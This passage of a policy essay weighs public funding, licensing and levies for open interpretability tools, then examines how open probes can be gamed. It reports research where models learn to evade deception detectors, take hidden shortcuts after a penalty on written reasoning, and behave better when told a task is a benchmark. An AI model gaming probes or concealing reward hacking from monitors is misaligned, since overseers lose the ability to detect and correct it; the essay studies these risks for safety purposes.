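So far, companies and their investors have taken many of the largest risks in this field. Google DeepMind trained more than a trillion parameters for Gemma Scope 2, and if autoencoders prove not to be useful, its shareholders will have borne most of the cost of finding that out. Companies also contribute to the tools that public researchers use. For example, NNsight runs on PyTorch, which began at Meta.

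Lockwood's *A critique of the call for public AI* makes a similar point about AI in general. It responds to a 2024 Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator report that cited Mazzucato in arguing that the US government should build its own AI systems, from data centres to models. Lockwood, who works in the AI infrastructure business, argues that industry, universities and governments already develop much of the underlying software together. He finds the appeal to Mazzucato too broad to show that AI would advance faster with more government involvement. These are fair points, but the profits from a jointly developed technology can still be divided very unevenly.

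A stronger reply comes from the Nobel Prize-winning economist William Nordhaus. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), he estimated how much of the benefit of new technology between 1948 and 2001 went to the firms that produced it. He concluded that they captured a "minuscule fraction" and that consumers got most of the rest, largely through lower prices. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, puts the innovators' share at about 2.2 per cent.

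That figure combines the share innovators capture at any one time, which Nordhaus put at 7 per cent, with the speed at which they lose their advantage. In a simplified version, let a be the initial share, d the rate at which it shrinks each year, and r the rate at which people discount future benefits. If the benefits of an invention last indefinitely, the innovator's share of their total value is

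a × r / (r + d)

With a discount rate of 9 per cent and an advantage that shrinks by 20 per cent a year, 7 per cent becomes about 2.2 per cent.

Nordhaus used this to question the high share prices of technology companies in the late 1990s. He showed that investors could justify adding about $6 trillion to the companies' value if the companies captured 90 per cent of the benefits of faster productivity growth. Their value did rise by close to that amount from 1995 to 2000, but 90 per cent is about 40 times the share he estimated for the whole economy. People who value an interpretability start-up at more than $1 billion may be making the same mistake, or they may know something about its customers that an average doesn't show.

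The average may be too low for AI companies, because it covers all private business outside farming, including industries where rivals can copy a good idea within months. Only a few companies can train the most advanced models, and a free tool won't help anyone else do it. If those few don't compete much on price, they could keep most of what the tool saves them. The Vanderbilt report warned of such an oligopoly. Lockwood replied that AI was one of the most fiercely competitive races private industry had ever seen, and cited 60-hour working weeks as evidence. Long hours suggest rivalry, but firms can compete hard for researchers while keeping prices up, in which case researchers capture much of the value.

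An open tool should give a company less of an advantage than its own inventions do, because rivals get the tool on the same day, so competition can start pushing prices down immediately.

Public funding can pay off even if firms keep a much larger share of the value than Nordhaus's historical average of 2.2 per cent. In the $23 million example, the public pays the whole $10 million and still gains as long as firms keep less than $13 million, or 57 per cent of the total value. That share is about 26 times the average. If firms kept 2.2 per cent, they would get about $500,000, and the public would gain $12.5 million after paying for the tool.

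Nordhaus's result therefore weakens the complaint that companies would profit from public research, but it doesn't show that the research needed public money. A company could have built a tool without public funding even if the tool greatly benefits consumers. Those consumers also aren't necessarily the taxpayers who funded the research, since people all over the world use American AI products.

### Reciprocal licences and Bayh-Dole

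Most open-source licences are either permissive or reciprocal. A permissive licence, such as the Apache 2.0 licence recommended for AI Forge projects, lets a company build the code into a closed product and keep its improvements secret. A reciprocal licence, such as the GNU General Public License, requires anyone who distributes a modified version to offer its source code on the same terms.

A reciprocal licence would return some improvements to the public, but big AI companies could often avoid its requirements. A company that modifies a library and runs it only on its own servers doesn't distribute it, so it doesn't have to share its changes. The stricter Affero version also covers modified software that people use over a network, but not a tool that only a company's own researchers use. A company could also read the published method and write its own code, which AI agents are making cheaper.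 Some firms would avoid the library altogether, and in the example each of them would lose $3 million of possible benefit. Reciprocal terms are most useful for sharing outsiders' repairs to tools like NNsight, which can help everyone, and least useful for recovering money.

A government could instead charge large companies for a licence and let everyone else use the tool for free. A fee of $400,000 from each of the five firms would exactly cover the public's loss. But the tool would no longer be open, since some users would have to pay. Also, no firm would pay more than it would cost to write a replacement.

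The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets American universities, nonprofits and small businesses own the patents on inventions they make with federal money, while the government keeps a free licence to use those inventions for its own purposes. The funding agency also has "march-in rights", which let it require an owner to license an invention to others in certain cases, such as when the owner isn't developing it.

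Congress passed the Bayh-Dole Act to get federally funded inventions into use, and the law is poorly suited to recovering money from AI companies. Interpretability researchers seldom patent their methods, so there is usually nothing to license. If a university did patent a publicly funded method, any royalties would go to the university and its inventors, and other researchers might need permission to use it. If the owner refused to license the method, march-in rights, which can let the funding agency require a license, could help. But an agency that wanted an open tool would do better to require open release in the grant.

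### Matching funds and levies

With matching funds, companies pay before anyone builds the tool. Suppose the government offers $8 million on condition that the firms provide the other $2 million. Without public money, the project collapsed if two of the five firms refused to pay. Now any one of them could pay the whole $2 million and still gain $1 million. Each might wait for another to pay first, but the project could go ahead even if four refused.

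A company that provides funding will usually want a say in what it funds. It may prefer tools that improve its products to tools that help outsiders find fault with them. Companies may also offer credits for their own models instead of cash. Credits with a list price of $1 million cost the company much less than that to supply.

Companies can't refuse to pay a levy. Tan and colleagues mention the "light dues" that shipowners pay towards lighthouses. Nobody can charge a ship for seeing a light at sea, so the authorities charge it when it comes into port. A government could similarly charge AI companies in the market where they sell their services. If the companies covered had combined sales of $100 billion, a levy of 0.02 per cent would raise $20 million a year, nearly nine times what NDIF costs.

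The levy would apply to foreign companies that sell in the country, but not to a foreign developer that gives its model away and earns nothing there. It would need a new law, and a finance ministry might later use the money for something else. Companies would pay the same whether or not they used the tools, which is a defect if the aim is to charge each firm for its benefit. But unlike a licence fee, the levy would give firms no reason to avoid the tools. Tan and colleagues think it matters who collects the dues, because the collector could end up deciding who gets access.

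### Access to models in return for support

Companies could also contribute access to the internals of their closed models, which public money can't easily buy. Suppose that letting outside researchers use the $10 million tool on those models raised the benefit to everyone other than the companies from $8 million to $12 million. The public would then gain $2 million after paying the full cost, even if the companies contributed no cash.

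A government can't withhold an open tool from a company that refuses access, so it needs something else to bargain with, such as membership of AI Forge, a federal contract or a share of the computing time it pays for.

The terms of any promised access would matter as much as the promise itself. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would study its models and safeguards from inside the company. Depending on the work, assessors can see source code, training data and saved versions of models from partway through training. Most outside evaluators get far less access.

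But OpenAI chose the assessors, and their time is short. Apollo is sending six people for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. Under the publication terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may say when OpenAI won't confirm something. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the arrangement appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised.

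A government negotiating for the public would want the company to give model access to researchers it hadn't chosen, for long enough to repeat one another's experiments, and with the right to publish their findings. If a company is confident about its model, granting this access might cost it less than paying a levy. A company that wants to protect trade secrets or keep its model's faults from being published might prefer to pay the levy.

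## How open release can change what the tools measure

If the tools outsiders use to examine a company's model are open, the company can run them first. If it finds a fault, it might repair it, or it might adjust the model until the readings look good and leave the fault in place. A good reading would then be weaker evidence that the model is sound.

Releasing a tool can affect later models in four ways:

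- Developers train a model on the tool's readings.
- A regulator or customer adopts the tool as an official test, and developers work towards a good score.
- Papers and documentation about the tool enter the text that later models learn from.
- Discoveries made with the tool change how developers build later models.

Some of this can happen with a private tool too, so secrecy would not always prevent it.

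### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for it. If a government judges emergency departments by how quickly they see patients after arrival, a hospital can improve its figures by hiring more doctors or by keeping patients waiting in ambulances outside.

Suppose developers train 1,000 models, 100 of which deceive their users. A probe flags 90 of the deceptive models and none of the honest ones. Developers could discard the flagged models or keep training each one until the probe stops flagging it. Suppose this extra training makes half of the flagged models honest, while the other half still deceive users but are no longer flagged.

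| What developers do with the 90 flagged models | Models released | Deceptive models released | Deceptive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release them anyway | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Discard them | 910 | 10 | 1.1% |
| Train them until the probe stops flagging them | 1,000 | 55 | 5.5% |

Training on the probe is better than ignoring it but worse than discarding the models it flags. The probe also stops detecting deceptive models after the training. It flagged 90 per cent of them at first, but it flags none of the 55 that remain.

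Let m be the number of deceptive models the probe misses, f the number it flags, and s the share of flagged models that training really fixes. The number of deceptive models released is then

m + f × (1 − s)

which equals the number from discarding only if s is 1. But an advanced model is very expensive to throw away, so a company has a strong reason to keep training it and hope that s is high. It can't find out what s is from the probe, because every model now passes.

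### Goodfire's plan for intentional design

*Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a February 2026 essay by Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, sets out the company's proposal to use interpretability tools routinely during training. It describes ordinary training as guess and check, in which developers train a model, test it, change something and try again. McGrath wants them to examine what a model is learning from each example and choose which lessons to keep, an approach he calls intentional design.

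McGrath's toy example is a text in which a model does simple arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts makes the model better at maths but also makes it talk like a pirate all the time. McGrath used a sparse autoencoder to split this change to the model into labelled parts, some about arithmetic and some about pirates. A developer could then keep the arithmetic parts and reject the rest. Deleting the pirate part of each change fails because the model learns the same thing another way, but McGrath says other procedures work.

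He also concedes the main objection, which is that a model learns to fool the probe if developers penalise it in the most direct way whenever the probe detects something bad. He thinks fairly simple changes to the procedure avoid this, and within a week Goodfire published an experiment to support his view.

### Where the 58 per cent came from

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, set out to reduce the number of facts a model invents. The usual way to change a model's behaviour is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Scoring factual claims is expensive because someone has to look each one up. The researchers therefore paid for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, to check a limited number of claims, and trained probes to imitate its verdicts. The model they wanted to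 improve was Gemma-3-12B, one of Google's open-weight models, and each round of training went as follows:

1. Gemma answers a question that calls for many facts.
2. One probe finds the factual claims in the answer, and another estimates whether each claim is invented.
3. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma has to decide whether to keep, withdraw or correct it.
4. A further probe scores the withdrawal or correction, and this score becomes the main part of Gemma's reward.

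The scoring probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma, which processed the same text as the model in training. That model could therefore raise its score only by writing something different, not by changing its own activations.

Computing the rewards for the first 300 rounds cost about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that the same job would have cost about $344,000 with Gemini.

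The headline figure of 58 per cent fewer invented facts is for a whole system, in which probes monitored Gemma's output and selected the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Only 10 of the 58 percentage points came from Gemma itself inventing less, and another 13 came from repairing individual errors. The remaining 35 came from inserting the corrections while Gemma was still writing the answer, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. Much of that last effect needed no reinforcement learning. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's blog post about the paper, reports that the effect produced a 24.9 per cent reduction when the original Gemma corrected itself in the same way.

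Gemma did not improve by saying less. It made an average of 63.4 checkable claims per answer after training and 63.6 before.

The probes also kept working, which matters more for this dispute. The scoring probes were just as good at picking successful corrections when the researchers moved them from the frozen copy to the trained model. The probe for detecting invented claims, which was not part of the reward, caught 56 per cent of those in the trained model's answers, and 85 per cent of its flags were right. Training seems to have changed Gemma's behaviour more than it changed the probes' readings.

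There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. The training lasted only 360 rounds, and Prasad and colleagues accept that longer training might produce a different result. Gemini helped both to label the training examples and to grade the final answers, so a mistake it makes consistently would not show up. Invented dates are also easy to train away, because a model usually gains nothing by inventing them. Deception could earn a model high scores elsewhere in its training, and then changing the behaviour may be harder than changing the tool's reading.

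Openness made this experiment easier. The model was free to download. Goodfire took its questions from Obeso and colleagues, who had built an earlier probe for invented facts, and based its probe design on published work. But Google could run the same experiment on Gemini without these public resources, because it has its own models, probes and data. Keeping trained probes secret wouldn't have stopped Goodfire either, since it trained its own.

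### Benson's warning and Nanda's reply

In the post *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, Benson called Goodfire's plan an instance of "the most forbidden technique", a phrase from the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. Benson warned that training a model against an interpretability technique eventually degrades the technique, and asked whether Goodfire was managing that risk properly.

Some replies were harsher. One commenter said the idea reminded them of a very clever design for a perpetual motion machine. Another argued that choosing which lessons a model learns would be safe only if developers understood every part of the model, because the unwanted lessons would otherwise collect in the parts they didn't understand.

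Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, had no opinion on Goodfire but thought the general idea of using interpretability tools in training could work in some form. His example is compassion. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away and out of sight. Byrnes thinks the brain is rewarding or punishing its own beliefs, much as a probe-based reward would, yet compassion doesn't wear off with age. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* still grants that the practice deserves its bad name, and quotes a 2022 warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who trains against a detector of bad thoughts is partly training for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts "that are harder to detect".

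Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied to the critics that the subject needs more research. He argued that all training rewards an imperfect proxy for what developers want. Most people accept this when the training targets a model's behaviour, and he sees no principled reason to forbid training that targets its internals. Internals might even be the best place to specify some things, such as whether a model did the right thing for the right reason or only because it knew someone was watching.

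Nanda also offered a way to tell safer uses from riskier ones. Training tends to take the easiest path to a higher reward, so fooling the tool has to be harder than learning the behaviour developers want. If that behaviour is easy to learn, the tool doesn't need to be very hard to fool, which may explain Goodfire's success with invented facts. Nanda was more worried about developers who retrain the probe every hundred steps or so, because this would push the model to become unreadable to any probe of that kind, not just the current one.

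The critics' best answer is that if developers train on a model's activations and the bad readings disappear, they have nothing further to check. If they train on its behaviour instead, they can still look for problems in its written reasoning, and in its activations if that reasoning becomes unreliable. Critics also expect companies to assume that a profitable technique is harmless until somebody proves otherwise.

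Both sides can be right about Goodfire's experiment, because Benson wrote that tools degrade "eventually", and 360 rounds on one kind of error can't show how long that takes. Later research does give reason for caution. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a 2026 conference paper, found that models trained against a deception detector can learn to evade it, even in a realistic programming task.

Developers can also use a detector without penalising what it finds. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) used a monitor to flag cheating during training. They confined what the model learned from flagged attempts to a separate set of parameters, then deleted those parameters at the end. This can also remove cheating the monitor missed, presumably because the model learns similar behaviour in the same parameters. They used simple monitors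 that read the model's text, and their models were small, so the method may not work with probes in a large model.

Nanda and McGrath defended research on training models with interpretability readings, but not its immediate use in the most powerful models. In *themanxloiner's shortform*, an online discussion of Goodfire's fundraising, McGrath wrote that he would endorse the technique for such a model only once someone had found a strong way to keep testing separate from training. He also thought it highly unlikely that the leading AI companies would be among Goodfire's main customers, since they would have every reason to copy the technique and use it without Goodfire. Goodfire has since agreed to study OpenAI's models during training. Studying a model is different from training it on the readings, but moving from one to the other would now be a much smaller practical step.

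### Google's accidental penalty

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. In October 2026 Google disclosed that it had accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts affect a model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a high score without doing the task properly, for example by writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't work. Dragan and Popa (2026) cited the episode in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write while reasoning.

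Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any model Google offers to the public. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61 per cent less, judging by how often it used words associated with cheating. But signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26 per cent, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty made it mention them less.

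If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking.

This experiment illustrates Goodhart's law well, but it is only an analogy for interpretability tools, because no tool in it read the model's activations. The penalty acted directly on the written reasoning that developers were reading, since reinforcement learning changes which text a model produces. Activations are the calculation itself, and a model may be unable to change them much without getting worse at its task. That would make internal readings harder to distort than written reasoning. But changes in activations would also be harder to notice, because anyone can reread written reasoning, while interpreting activations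 requires a working tool.

Cheng points out that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what appears in their reasoning, so the same accident might have had less effect on other companies' models.

### When a tool becomes an official test

Suppose a regulator decides that a company may release a model only if an open probe finds little sign of deception. The company can then run the probe every day during development, and its engineers will keep the versions that score well. Choosing versions this way favours any that score well for the wrong reasons, even if the engineers never train on the readings or intend to cheat.

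A secret test slows this down, but doesn't prevent it. If an unsafe version has a 10 per cent chance of passing by luck, and the company submits 20 unsafe versions that each have a separate chance, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

With only three attempts, it is about 0.27. So a secret test also needs a limit on attempts. Testers can enforce one if they run the test themselves, but nobody can count how often a company runs a tool it has downloaded.

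Demand for official tests of a model's internals may grow, because tests of behaviour are getting harder to trust. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34 per cent of attempts at a task that invited cheating. The rate fell to 7 per cent when peralice added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57 per cent without it and 53 per cent with it). This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. It also measured only behaviour, so it doesn't show whether a probe would have given the same reading with and without the line.

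A regulator who saw results like these might well want a probe that detects whether a model classifies its input as a test. Companies that needed a good score on that probe to sell their products would then have a reason to optimise for it too.

### Models that have read about the tools

Language models learn from public text that includes papers and code about interpretability, so a model could learn how developers examine models like itself. This depends more on publishing a description of a tool than on releasing the tool, because a detailed paper about a closed tool would enter the training data as easily as an open tool's documentation. A company could also expose a model to a private tool by training it on internal documents or having it use the tool.

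Knowing about a test matters only if it changes what a model does, and some evidence suggests that it can. *Why do models task game*, a study of why models exploit flaws in their tasks, found that beliefs about oversight and the grader's capability influenced DeepSeek v4 Pro. Apollo Research and OpenAI used invented documents to teach versions of a model from different points in its reinforcement learning that their grader liked one thing and their users or developers another. The later versions sided more with the grader.

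*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on a different model, Ai2's open Olmo 3, and did not find the effect. The effect may depend on the model, or on how much reinforcement learning the model has had.

All these studies examined models' behavior. A model exposed to information about a probe would still have to change its activations in the right way to alter the probe's reading, and exposure alone does not establish that it can.

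Developers could remove interpretability papers from the training data, but AI agents now do part of the research, and a model that knew nothing about sparse autoencoders would be a poor assistant to someone studying them. Removing only the details of particular tests would lose much less of this useful knowledge.

### Models built differently

Tools can also change models when a discovery leads to a better design, even if nobody is trying to improve a reading. For example, the discovery of induction heads helped to inspire the H3 design. A company can use its own discoveries in private, but its rivals can use them only if it publishes them or somebody leaks them. Openness therefore matters more for this kind of change than for training on a probe.

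Christopher Potts gives another example in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. Researchers studying image models noticed that the models were using a few unimportant background patches as a kind of scratchpad. They gave the models some spare tokens, called registers, to use instead. This design change improved the models and also made them easier to read, because the maps showing which parts of an image a model attends to became cleaner.

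New model designs could also make a tool useless. For instance, software that traces a calculation through attention may not work on a model that uses some other mechanism. Users will usually notice this kind of failure, and researchers can then adapt the tool. Training a model on a tool's readings is more dangerous because the tool can keep producing plausible numbers that no longer mean anything.

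### Held-out tools

A held-out tool is one that developers keep out of training so that its readings remain an independent check. In the 1,000-model example, suppose a held-out tool flags 80 per cent of deceptive models, even among those that have learned to pass the first probe. It would flag 44 of the 55 that remained and leave 11, nearly as good as discarding every flagged model at the start. But if it worked much like the first probe, the same models might get past both. If it flagged only 10 of the 55, 45 would remain.

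A tool held out of training is worth having only if it fails in different cases from the tools used in training. Goodfire suggests using tools that need little computation, such as sparse autoencoders, during training, where extra computation slows the work, and saving more demanding tools for a thorough examination before release. McGrath is most optimistic about AI agents that would have plenty of time to investigate a finished model. He admits that the most successful tools so far rely on the same assumption about how models represent information, which limits how different they can be. He also admits that nobody has yet properly tested using some tools in training and holding others out.

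A company can keep some of its own tools out of training, but it will be tempted to train against them. If one of these tools finds a serious fault a week before a planned release, the quickest response may be to train the model until the tool's reading improves. The company then has no independent check left, and outsiders may never learn what happened.

A public body could instead keep some tools secret and use them only for official tests, so its staff would have no release date to meet. But they would have to run a secret tool on a secret model, which is awkward under the present arrangements for outside access. In the NDIF design, researchers send their experiments to the model's host, so a developer that hosted its own model would see the tool.

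The testers could ask for the model's activations and apply the probe on their own machines. For a model the size of Qwen3-8B, one layer produces 4,096 numbers per token, or about 8 kilobytes at two bytes each. A million tokens would take about 8 gigabytes, which is manageable, but a tool that needs every layer would require too much data. The developer would still see which texts and layer the testers requested, so the testers would have to request extra ones to hide which they were using.

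### Staged release and outside scrutiny

Secrecy also makes bad tools harder to detect. Because saliency methods were public, researchers could test them, and they discovered that some saliency maps barely changed when they scrambled part of the model. vigji could challenge a result from Apollo and OpenAI while taking a training course because Ai2 had published versions of Olmo 3 from before and after the model's relevant training. vigji also released the code, the documents and the output of every test, so others can check that work.

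If testers kept a probe in reserve, nobody outside their group could check it for faults. A faulty probe might clear a dangerous model or block a safe one, and the model's developer would have no way to contest the result. A small group of testers would also find faults more slowly than thousands of users would.

Staged release is a compromise in which testers first share a tool in confidence with a few independent researchers, then publish it later. A probe fits one model, so testers could publish it with little loss once the developer withdraws that model. The public would then learn whether the test had been any good, though too late to affect decisions about that model. Before publication, the independent researchers would have to catch any serious errors, and the public would have to trust whoever chose those researchers.

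A public body could publish a method, the code for training probes with it, and its error rates on open-weight models. It could initially withhold only the trained probes for official tests and the examples used to make them, much as an exam board publishes its syllabus and past papers but keeps this year's questions secret. Researchers could then check the method, though not the particular probes. But a developer could train its own probe by the same method and optimise against that, so at least some of the withheld tools would have to use unpublished methods.

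How much secrecy is worthwhile depends on how much people rely on the tools as a check, which so far is very little. Nanda does not yet trust any lie detector for language models, and regards the use of interpretability in companies' safety reports as experimental. Potts gives the example of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became excessively flattering in 2025. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later training and the model's instructions, without using interpretability tools.

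Keeping most tools secret would therefore prevent a great deal of scrutiny to protect a check that hardly anyone uses yet. Open release is the better default for libraries, general methods, and artefacts for models that anyone can download. There is a good case for holding back only the few trained detectors on which a regulator bases decisions.

Even probes that testers kept secret would become less useful over time. Each time a model failed an official test, its developer would learn a little about what the testers were looking for, and after enough failures the testers would need a new probe. Probes are cheap to train, so most of the money would go on labelling new examples and developing methods different enough from the published ones to catch what those miss.
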